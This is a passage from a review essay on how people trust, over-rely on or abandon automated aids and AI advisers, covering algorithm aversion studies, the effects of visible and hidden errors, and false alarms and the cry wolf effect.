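They also found that opinions of the AI carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was three to four points higher at the start of the next, though the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. The researchers call this a departure from rationality. That seems a little harsh, since participants had no way of knowing this, and a system that is bad at grammar might well be bad at other things. Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread less widely in their plant, where distrust of one function of an automatic component reduced trust in its other functions but not in separate components. A conversational assistant does everything through one window, so people see fewer boundaries between components, and errors in the task it does worst may lead them to disuse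 it for the task it does best.

Perceived utility does not easily explain some older results on monitoring, which Dzindolet and colleagues discuss. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people perform two flight simulation tasks by hand while automation monitored a third. People relied too much on the automation both when it was right 87.5% of the time and when it was right only 56.25% of the time. They were more vigilant when its accuracy alternated between the two figures every ten minutes. Dzindolet and colleagues reply that greater reliability should affect use only if it lifts the aid above people's estimate of their own ability. That could explain why an improvement makes no difference to people who still rate themselves higher, but it hardly explains why they would rely too much on a system that is wrong nearly half the time. They may just have been busy with the other tasks, since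 people in the same research who had only the automated task to watch did not over-rely on it.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

People may lose more trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this by having participants search for targets using an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors on either difficult trials alone or both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and they performed worse overall.

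The reasoning behind this reaction works well for judging people. A lookout who misses a soldier standing in the open will almost certainly miss one hiding in the bushes. But an aid that works differently from a person may fail on cases that a person finds easy, and those errors are then weak evidence of how it does on hard cases. They are also the errors a person can most easily correct.

Suppose a person gets 98 of 100 easy cases right and 65 of 100 hard ones. One aid makes 20 errors, all on easy cases, and another makes 20, all on hard cases, so both are 90% reliable. If the person ignores the first aid on easy cases and follows it on hard ones, they will make 2 errors in 200. If they follow the second aid everywhere, they will make 20. The first aid is therefore far more useful to someone who knows where it makes its errors. The participants in 2006 turned away from the aid on the difficult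 trials, where such a person would need it most.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same effect with a generative AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. They recruited 577 US adults, who first watched ten demonstrations of the tool. In each one, participants saw a sketch and somebody's written prompt, predicted whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The tool made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the demonstrations. Some participants saw errors only on the simplest diagrams, and others only on the most complex.

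Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with prompts they would write themselves. A success would earn them 50 cents. For each diagram, the experimenters drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the random price and used the tool. Participants did best to bid what they thought using the tool was worth, because a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a price worth paying.

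The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were statistically significant. The table compares these bids with what the chance would be worth to someone who cared only about average winnings and expected to succeed as often as the tool should. The third column uses the error rate in the demonstrations alone, and the last column combines it with the Beta(13,1) prior.

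| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Worth at the observed error rate | Worth with a Beta(13,1) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | $0.46 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | $0.42 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | $0.38 |

Going from one error to five reduced the average bid by 6 cents. Taking the error rates at face value would have reduced it by 20 cents, and an optimist who updates correctly would have bid 8 cents less. So these participants did not overreact to errors, and neither did those in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. But their bids were surprisingly low even for the tool that had failed only once. They may have disliked gambling, or doubted their ability to write good prompts, which would make even a good tool worth less to them.

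It made little difference whether the tool got easy or hard diagrams wrong. People bid $0.23 on average after seeing easy errors and $0.25 after seeing hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The penalty for easy errors also did not grow when there were several of them. In another test, Anthis and colleagues found that bids after three easy errors were no more than 5 cents above bids after five hard ones. They had specified this result in advance as a sign that easy errors are especially damaging to trust, but it is weak support because going from one error to five changed bids by only 6 cents. The matching comparison, between one easy error and three hard ones, narrowly missed significance.

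This result may differ from the one in 2006 for several reasons. One is that some errors are easier to notice than others. Someone searching for a target can easily tell that an aid has missed an obvious one, but may never notice that it missed a target they couldn't find either. An aid that misses easy targets can therefore seem to make more errors than an equally reliable aid that misses hard ones. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw the result of every demonstration and a summary at the end, so the two kinds of error were equally visible.

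Anthis and colleagues offer their own explanation, which distinguishes how well a tool's pattern of errors matches people's expectations from how clearly people can see the pattern. A calculator, very unlike a person, is superb at arithmetic and useless at everything else, but people don't mind because they know what it can do. The demonstrations ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so participants could quickly learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams. They might have reacted worse to errors with no obvious pattern, which Anthis and colleagues propose to test next.

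People may also have become used to AI that fails at easy things. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. Participants who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

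The two experiments may also conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Madhavan and colleagues measured trust and agreement with the aid on particular trials, while Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to pay. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants in the diagram experiment did react significantly worse to easy errors. The bids could also fit a small penalty for easy errors of 2 or 3 cents, which is about as much as two additional errors lowered the bids.

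### Knowing better and refusing anyway

The explanations so far concern what people believe about the aid or themselves, but some people may also refuse an aid because of what following it would mean for them. The illusion of control and the Cameron students' scruples about their coupons are examples. Responsibility is a related motive, since a person who follows a machine's bad advice still has to answer for the decision and can't pass much of the blame to the machine.

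Rieger and colleagues asked participants to rate how far their adviser took responsibility for its actions. In the X-ray task, the average rating was 5.1 for the human expert, 3.0 for the decision support system and 2.7 for the AI, and the gap was similar in the other two tasks. Participants also trusted the human expert more. But when asked who should assess their own loan applications, they preferred either machine to a person. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people who are being judged care most about objectivity. People may also mind a machine's decisions less when they don't have to defend those decisions themselves.

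*The dynamics of trust* reports two simulated process control experiments in which trust affected how people allocated tasks to a human partner in the same way as to automation, but less strongly. This may be because handing a task to a person also hands over some of the responsibility, so less depends on trust. This evidence is all indirect, because none of these researchers varied how much responsibility participants had and then observed how they used the aid.

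The control and responsibility motives don't explain why errors reduce trust, because someone who wants to make their own decisions has that motive before the aid has made any errors. These motives can explain why people resist an aid, and perhaps why they are quick to accept an error as grounds for dropping it.

It is therefore important to know whether a person who rejects a better aid has made an appraisal error or an intent error, which Beck and colleagues originally called an action error. The user who is 80% accurate alone should expect 83% accuracy from the aid. If they switch it off after estimating that it is right 70% of the time, they have made an appraisal error, but if they estimate 83% and still switch it off, they have made an intent error.

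The perfect automation schema, the reaction to easy errors and an inflated view of oneself all produce appraisal errors, while the wish for control produces intent errors. Researchers can often separate the two by asking people to estimate their own accuracy and the aid's before they choose, but they did so in few of the experiments on disuse, and in many they treated any refusal as a sign of distrust.

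Another way to isolate intent errors is to use an aid that makes no mistakes. *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2025) used one in a simulation of soldiers' decisions about whether to fire. Some participants could rely on the aid's advice, and correct decisions earned 0, 3 or 6 credit points, depending on the group. If people believe such an aid is infallible and still overrule it, the reason can't be its errors or a low opinion of its accuracy.

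## Do people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's?

The Cameron students who turned down the contrast detector might also have turned down a person who made the same errors. Psychologists who study forecasting make a stronger claim, that people abandon a machine over a mistake they would forgive in a human. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use the title phrase to mean choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm. They count any formula or rule that turns data into a forecast as an algorithm. In their example, a driver leaves the usual route on a hunch and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most people would think little of this, but many would hesitate to trust a satnav again after the same mistake.

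### Watching a model make forecasts

In the first of their five studies, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They read the files of real past applicants to an MBA programme, including test scores and interview ratings, and forecast how each had ranked among classmates on a measure of later success. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

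The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, again with the right answers. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then made ten paid forecasts, worth $1 each if they came within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. The model was the better choice, with average winnings of $1.78 against $1.38.

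People who had watched the model make forecasts were much less likely to choose it. In two other studies, online participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers and made only one paid forecast. In another, people chose between the model's forecasts and those of a participant from the first study.

| Study | Task | Model's rival | Rival's extra error in practice | Approximate fall in choice of the model |
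|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA students | Oneself | 15% | 41 points |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Oneself | 97% | 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | Oneself | 90% | 16 points |
| 4 | MBA students | Another participant | 15% | 24 points |

The last column compares people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. Its values are rough calculations from the published test statistics and assume that about half of the people compared chose the model. In Study 2, the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the aversion appeared under three payment rules.

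Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters in practice, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it work, although in Study 3a the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was smaller in the airline studies, where the model made about half as much error as the participants. The model's larger advantage may partly explain this, but those studies also differed in their participants and payment.

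### Why being better did not save the model

Confidence in the model fell in all four studies that compared people who had seen it perform with people who had not. Confidence in the human fell significantly only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a person's, even when the model's are smaller.

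Across the studies, however, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. In Study 1, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70, while people who had seen both perform gave nearly equal ratings of 2.63 and 2.66.

Some participants seem to have chosen against their own estimates. In Study 1, people who had seen both forecasters thought, on average, that the model would come within five percentiles 37% of the time and that they themselves would do so 32% of the time. Yet they were among the least likely to choose the model. This looks more like an intent error than an appraisal error, although they gave these estimates after choosing, and some may have rated themselves above the model despite the averages.

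Participants in every group thought that the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect prediction. The data therefore don't support the idea that people choose a human because a human might get the answer exactly right, while a formula will always be a little off. In Study 3b, among participants who rated the model more likely to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

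A more promising explanation is that people expect humans to improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, also found that people assume algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. If that were true, an error would predict an algorithm's next forecast better than a person's, and some leniency towards the person would make sense. There was little reason for leniency in these studies, because participants got no feedback during the paid forecasts and so had almost no chance to improve.

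People's confidence in themselves also affected whether they chose the model. In Study 2, participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target, were less likely to choose the model than those under the other payment rules. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). The easier target helped the model as well, so it was a poor reason to choose their own forecasts instead.

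The problem may persist as algorithms improve. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later argued that people may refuse even the best possible algorithm in fields such as investing and medicine. These fields are inherently uncertain, so even that algorithm will make plenty of errors for people to see.

### What would show a double standard

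If people choose a model less often after watching it forecast, they are reacting to its errors. To show a double standard, researchers need evidence that the same error reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a person.

Most of the 2015 studies are poorly suited to this question because they compared the model with the participants themselves. Participants had years of evidence about their own judgement and none about the model, so 15 practice forecasts should change their opinion of the model much more than their opinion of themselves. Study 4 is a fairer comparison because participants knew neither the model nor the other person. The table shows how often they thought each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth.

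| | Estimate by people who had seen neither | Estimate by people who had seen this forecaster only | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Another person | 45% | 37% | 14% |

The estimate for the model was 15 points lower among people who had watched it, and the estimate for the person was 8 points lower. The drop was larger for the model, but people had also expected more of it, and its performance fell 35 points short of their expectations, compared with 31 for the person. The two estimates ended up nearly equal, and both were still about twice as high as they should have been, or more. So people stopped thinking the model was better than the person, but they did not come to think it was worse. An unbiased observer who began with the same high expectations might have revised them in much the same way.

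A cleaner test keeps the error the same and changes only who made it. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two such studies, with 1,199 people. Participants judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human errors when told that humans conventionally made the decisions. This suggests that people are harsh partly because using an algorithm breaks with custom, and this reaction may fade in jobs where people get used to machines. Someone who judges an algorithm's error harshly may still be willing to use the algorithm.

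Evidence on whether people use machines less than human advisers after errors is mixed. Quartz's *people dump ai advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans* describes an experiment by Andrew Prahl and others in which participants received bad advice. Afterwards, they relied on a human adviser only about 5% less, but their reliance on an AI adviser fell much more. In the simulated office search, however, people agreed less with a human teammate than with a robot after the same obvious error. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tried to separate doubts about an algorithm's ability from a plain dislike of choosing one, and found no systematic preference for human answers over algorithmic ones.

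Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the term "algorithm aversion." *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to any failure to follow correct algorithmic advice. In its aircraft identification task, the rate was 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at the US military academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These rates of disuse are high, but they would show a double standard only if people accepted the same advice more readily from a person.

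### When people prefer the machine

People often start out preferring advice from algorithms to advice from other people. In 2019 the psychologist Jennifer Logg and two colleagues reported experiments in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals with forecasting experience.

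These results are easier to reconcile with the 2015 studies than the two names suggest, because participants in both who had not seen the machine fail thought well of it. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in the human. Before seeing a detector fail, the Cameron students likewise predicted that it would make far fewer errors than a fellow student.

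People's preference for AI or humans also depends on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Qin, Zhou and colleagues, combined studies that compared the two preferences. It included the 2015 studies, Logg's experiments and two of the Cameron papers, and covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants in all, according to MIT Sloan. Coders rated each setting on whether AI seemed more capable than humans and whether the task called for personal treatment. The analysis compared the average preference in four kinds of setting using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. A positive value means people preferred AI.

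| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

These figures divide the settings at the median rating on each scale. People preferred AI only when it seemed capable and the task did not seem to need a personal touch, and even then the preference was small. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, 80% of new studies in such settings should find a value between −0.26 and 0.66, so some will find that people prefer humans. The settings also differed in many other ways, so the pattern can't prove that these two perceptions caused the preferences.

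The need for personal treatment may help explain why the 2015 results differed between tasks. Participants rated humans as better than the model at treating each MBA student individually, but not at treating each US state individually. Watching the model also reduced its popularity much more in the MBA studies. A formula can overlook an applicant's unusual history, and people probably think this is less likely to happen with a state.

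Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered two decades of experiments on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). It concludes that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

An average preference doesn't show whether people apply a double standard, because someone can prefer a machine at first and still judge its errors more harshly than a person's. But these findings are evidence against the idea that people dislike machines in general and only use errors as an excuse.

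### Mistakes that anyone can spot

Some errors put people off more than others. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman reported four experiments on this in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (2026). They call a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it as one. A forecast that Alaska has more airline passengers than California would probably be blatant. A forecast that ranks two mid-table states twenty places too far apart might be just as wrong, but few people would notice.

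In the first experiment, participants avoided an algorithm that had made blatant mistakes, but they avoided it less when they were given more expertise. This is a little surprising, since an expert can spot more mistakes. One possible reason is that experts can also see what the algorithm gets right, so a single absurd answer affects their overall opinion less.

Two further experiments compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. The blatant mistakes put participants off more, both when a predictive model made them in an estimation task and when a large language model made them in a reasoning task. Participants also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. This is strong evidence against a general double standard, because the only difference was who or what made the mistake.

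In their remaining experiment, Müller-Trede and colleagues directly replicated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, presumably one from 2015, and found that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there as well. The 2015 data hint at this. In Study 3b, people who had watched the model thought it more likely to make a "really bad estimate" than people who had not (about 4.4 versus 3.8 on a nine-point scale). If a few absurd forecasts caused most of the aversion, the model's better average performance would not have reduced it much.

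These findings are compatible with the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which easy and hard errors were equally visible and did almost the same damage. Together, the results suggest that easy errors do more harm than hard ones mainly because people notice them more, and only a little because they seem stupid.

### Errors that nobody points out

If people lose trust in an aid only when they notice its errors, we would expect them to keep relying on one whose errors they can't detect, however bad it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this with conversational AI in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got only about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered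 those five again.

In the first two experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the four. In the fifth and final conversation, it always disagreed, and the researchers measured how often participants adopted its answer.

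The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 never did. In both experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made the test much harder for the adviser. The last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. About half of these students had conversations, and their results are below.

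| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had been right half the time | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, an adviser's record strongly affected how persuasive it was. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The difference between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 was not statistically significant.) The other students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint from an AI assistant instead of a conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer people, but the pattern was the same (25% and 6% with feedback, 19% and 16% without).

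Of the students who had learned from accurate feedback that the adviser was reliable, 67% then gave up a correct answer on its advice. This is misuse rather than a success for the students, and a sensible level of trust made it more likely. Even the always-wrong adviser in Experiment 1 persuaded 61% of people who knew its record. The question had only two answers, so anyone who expected the adviser to be wrong again should have picked the other one.

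Participants without feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser argued against their answer, they accepted 81% of the true alternatives but only 48% of the false ones. They resisted individual bad arguments without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. In Experiment 2, participants rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the always-wrong one, yet followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they hold an error against the adviser. A person who disagrees with an adviser about physics can't be sure which of them is mistaken.

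### The same record from a person and from an AI

Experiment 4 compared an AI adviser, now GPT-5, with human advisers, who were other participants and also had to argue for assigned answers. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone received feedback. The analysis covered 263 people who received advice. Nobody told them whether their adviser was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one.

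Across all conversations, people agreed with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The AI already led in the first conversation, before either had a track record. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For the human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

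Errors therefore reduced the AI's persuasiveness much more than a person's, as expected from algorithm aversion. Yet the AI with the mixed record was still at least as persuasive as the humans. As in Study 4 of the 2015 paper, the machine started higher, lost more and ended up roughly level with the human.

The human and AI advisers gave different advice, so this is not a clean test of a double standard either. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. When arguing for a true answer, humans made a false statement in 35% of conversations and the AI in about 5%. People may have given human advisers little credit for a right answer when the reason for it was silly. People's guesses about who they were talking to made no clear difference to persuasion: the human advisers persuaded 51% of those who took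 them for an AI and 47% of those who took them for a person.

None of the four experiments produced disuse, because it is sensible to drop an adviser that is right half the time or less on two-option questions. They do show that errors can lead to disuse only if people find out about them. The participants had no money at stake and encountered the adviser only five times in one session, so people with more to lose might check its answers themselves. But many users of conversational AI ask about things they don't know, and often find out late, or never, whether the answer was right.

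Dietvorst and colleagues had similarly expected people to accept algorithms more readily if the errors were hidden, as they often are from patients whose doctors use an algorithm, or if there were very few errors to see. As an example of the second case, they cite Nate Silver's model of the 2012 US presidential election, which won over much of the press after correctly calling all 50 states, though few forecasters can expect such a record.

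Feedback led people to abandon a useless adviser in one set of experiments and a useful model in the other, so seeing an aid's errors is not enough to show people when it is worth using. People can also abandon an aid over a few glaring mistakes but keep using a worse one whose mistakes look plausible.

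## Do false alarms drive people away more than misses do?

Parasuraman and Riley argued that false alarms cause most disuse. Laboratory experiments partly support this, but the best evidence from working air traffic controllers does not. The argument is plausible because people lose trust in an aid mainly over the errors they notice. A false alarm interrupts them, and they usually find out soon afterwards that nothing was wrong, whereas a miss is silent and they may learn of it late or never. False alarms also outnumber misses in most warning systems because the dangers are rare.

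### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

Suppose a danger is present in 1% of cases, and a detector catches 95% of the dangers but also sounds an alarm in 5% of the safe cases. This is a good detector, with a d' of about 3.3. In 10,000 cases there will be 100 dangers, of which it catches 95, and 9,900 safe cases, of which 495 set it off anyway. The share of its alarms that are true is

positive predictive value = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

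The positive predictive value is the probability that a danger is present when the alarm sounds. Here, five alarms in six are false, although the detector is right in 95% of all cases. The negative predictive value, the probability that there is no danger when the detector is silent, is much higher, at 9,405/9,410, or more than 99.9%.

Both values depend on how common the danger is and how good the detector is. If half the cases were dangerous, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true. Medical tests follow the same arithmetic. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that one person in 1,000 has and a test that wrongly gives 1% of healthy people a positive result. About 11 people in every 1,000 test positive, but only one of them has the disease.

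Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that crashes are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings drivers get of an impending crash would be true, even though engineers already had cheap, reliable radar and accurate detection algorithms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) wrote in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value.

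The table shows how raising the imaginary detector's threshold would trade false alarms for misses in 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 1 | 1,571 | 6% |
| As in the example | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| High | 83 | 17 | 98 | 46% |
| Very high | 61 | 39 | 13 | 82% |

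The designer would have to let the detector miss nearly one danger in five for half of its alarms to be true. Designers typically choose a low threshold instead because they assume misses are worse than false alarms, according to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007).

### Compliance and reliance

In 2001 and 2004, the industrial engineer Joachim Meyer argued that complying with an alarm when it sounds is different from relying on it while it is silent. Rational users would base their compliance on the alarm's positive predictive value (the probability that there is a hazard when it sounds) and their reliance on its negative predictive value (the probability that there is no hazard when it is silent). Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast has good reason to doubt it when it sounds, but no reason to check for smoke while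 it is silent.

False alarms should therefore make people respond slowly to alarms or ignore them, without making them doubt that all is well when the alarm is silent. Misses should make people keep checking for themselves, which takes attention away from their other work, but they should still respond promptly when the alarm sounds.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (published in *Human Factors* in 2007), tested these predictions with 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in position while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range. The value left that range in 40 of the 80 trials, each 30 seconds long.

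One group had no aid. The other three heard a spoken alert when their aid detected a failure. One aid was perfect, and the other two were each right 60% of the time, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. The students knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which type of error it made.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
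| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Students' sensitivity (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The false alarms reduced compliance. Students who had heard them took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also detected failures less well than students with no aid. The misses did not reduce compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid agreed with every alarm and responded as fast as those with the perfect aid.

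Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well the students tracked the target in the opening seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. Yet their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The false alarms apparently damaged reliance as well as compliance, but the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that false alarms damage reliance more than misses do.

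The poor tracking may also have a cause other than distrust. The aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so its users knew at the start of each trial that an alert was probably seconds away, and they may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for it. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that these students then took longer to decide. That does not rule it out, because people who distrust an alarm may well look at the gauge beforehand and check it again afterwards. The false alarms reduced reliance more in where these students looked than in the answers they gave. When the aid correctly stayed silent for a whole trial, they agreed with it 92% of the time, almost as often as students with the perfect aid (93%).

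False alarms here affected both compliance and reliance, while misses affected only reliance, so the two are not fully independent. Meyer's analysis still works as an account of how people should respond to an alarm, but it describes their actual behaviour less well. People may have two kinds of trust in an alarm, or a single general trust that false alarms damage more. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule out the second possibility.

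### Why false alarms might damage both

One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice, so people come to see the aid as unreliable in general. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested this by making the two types of error equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Before each grid they saw a red cue for "present" or a green cue for "absent", and after each answer they learned whether they had been right.

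False alarms still reduced reliance on the green cues. In two of the groups, 90% of the green cues were correct. A green cue made students less inclined to report a 3 in the group where 95% of the red cues were also correct, but it made no measurable difference in the group where only 75% were. Compliance with the red cues, however, was about the same whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were correct.

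Visibility alone therefore can't explain the asymmetry, although people may still pay closer attention to red cues than to green ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. If so, anything that lowers their trust in an aid will make them doubt it when it gives no alarm. All four groups also did worse than if they had copied the cue every time, even when the cues were right more than 90% of the time, so this was disuse by the aid-alone benchmark.

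### When misses cost more

Wickens, who worked on the Illinois gauge experiment, reached a different conclusion in the 2007 study with Colcombe. Student pilots watched a display of nearby aircraft for potential collisions while performing a tracking task that stood in for flying. An imperfect alert helped them. In one experiment, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In another, with a lower threshold, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

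The pilots complied less with the alerts when the threshold was lower, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses did enough harm to justify a higher rate of false alarms. But in a dissertation on four experiments with the same kind of display, Colcombe reported that higher false alarm rates made people worse at their other task.

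The predictive values help to reconcile the 2007 result with the gauge experiment. In the 2007 study, conflicts occurred in more than half of the encounters, so the lower threshold produced more true alarms as well as more false ones. The positive predictive value fell only from 78% to 72%, while the negative predictive value rose from 71% to 82%. In the gauge experiment, the aid with false alarms had a positive predictive value of 56%, compared with 100% for the perfect aid. When the danger is common, a designer can prevent six misses by accepting six more false alarms. For the imaginary detector with a 1% base rate, going from the second threshold in the table to the lowest one prevents 4 misses and adds 1,076 false alarms. Few people are likely to welcome that exchange, regardless of how the student pilots responded.

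### Crying wolf

The "cry wolf effect" is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, to alarms after many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students doing a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

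When people cannot tell true alarms from false ones, matching their response rate to the share of alarms that are true produces more errors than an all-or-none policy. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all will be right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random quarter of them will be right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75).

The most complete cry wolf response is to switch the alarm off. This is worse than ignoring most alarms in one respect, because the operator can no longer respond to one that seems serious. In 1988, the year after the Chase collision, the psychologist Robert Sorkin published *Why are people turning off our alarms?* He and David Woods had shown in 1985 that adding an alarm may improve a person's performance only if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

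*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that the cry wolf effect depends heavily on whether people can check an alarm. In four experiments, 256 people ran a simulated chemical plant. A detector showed a red or green light for each container of the product, and participants decided whether to rework the container while also ordering chemicals. The detector always caught 80% of the bad containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how common bad containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

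In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true at least 70% of the time responded to nearly all. Many individuals were not probability matching, although these averages look like it. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Since responding to a false alarm carried the same penalty as ignoring a true one, the people who ignored alarms that were mostly false were making the best choice available.

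In the second experiment, participants could check a container in about eight seconds, and the cry wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Doubling the work of checking made little difference, but when participants had a third task to do, those whose alarms were 90% false ignored most of them.

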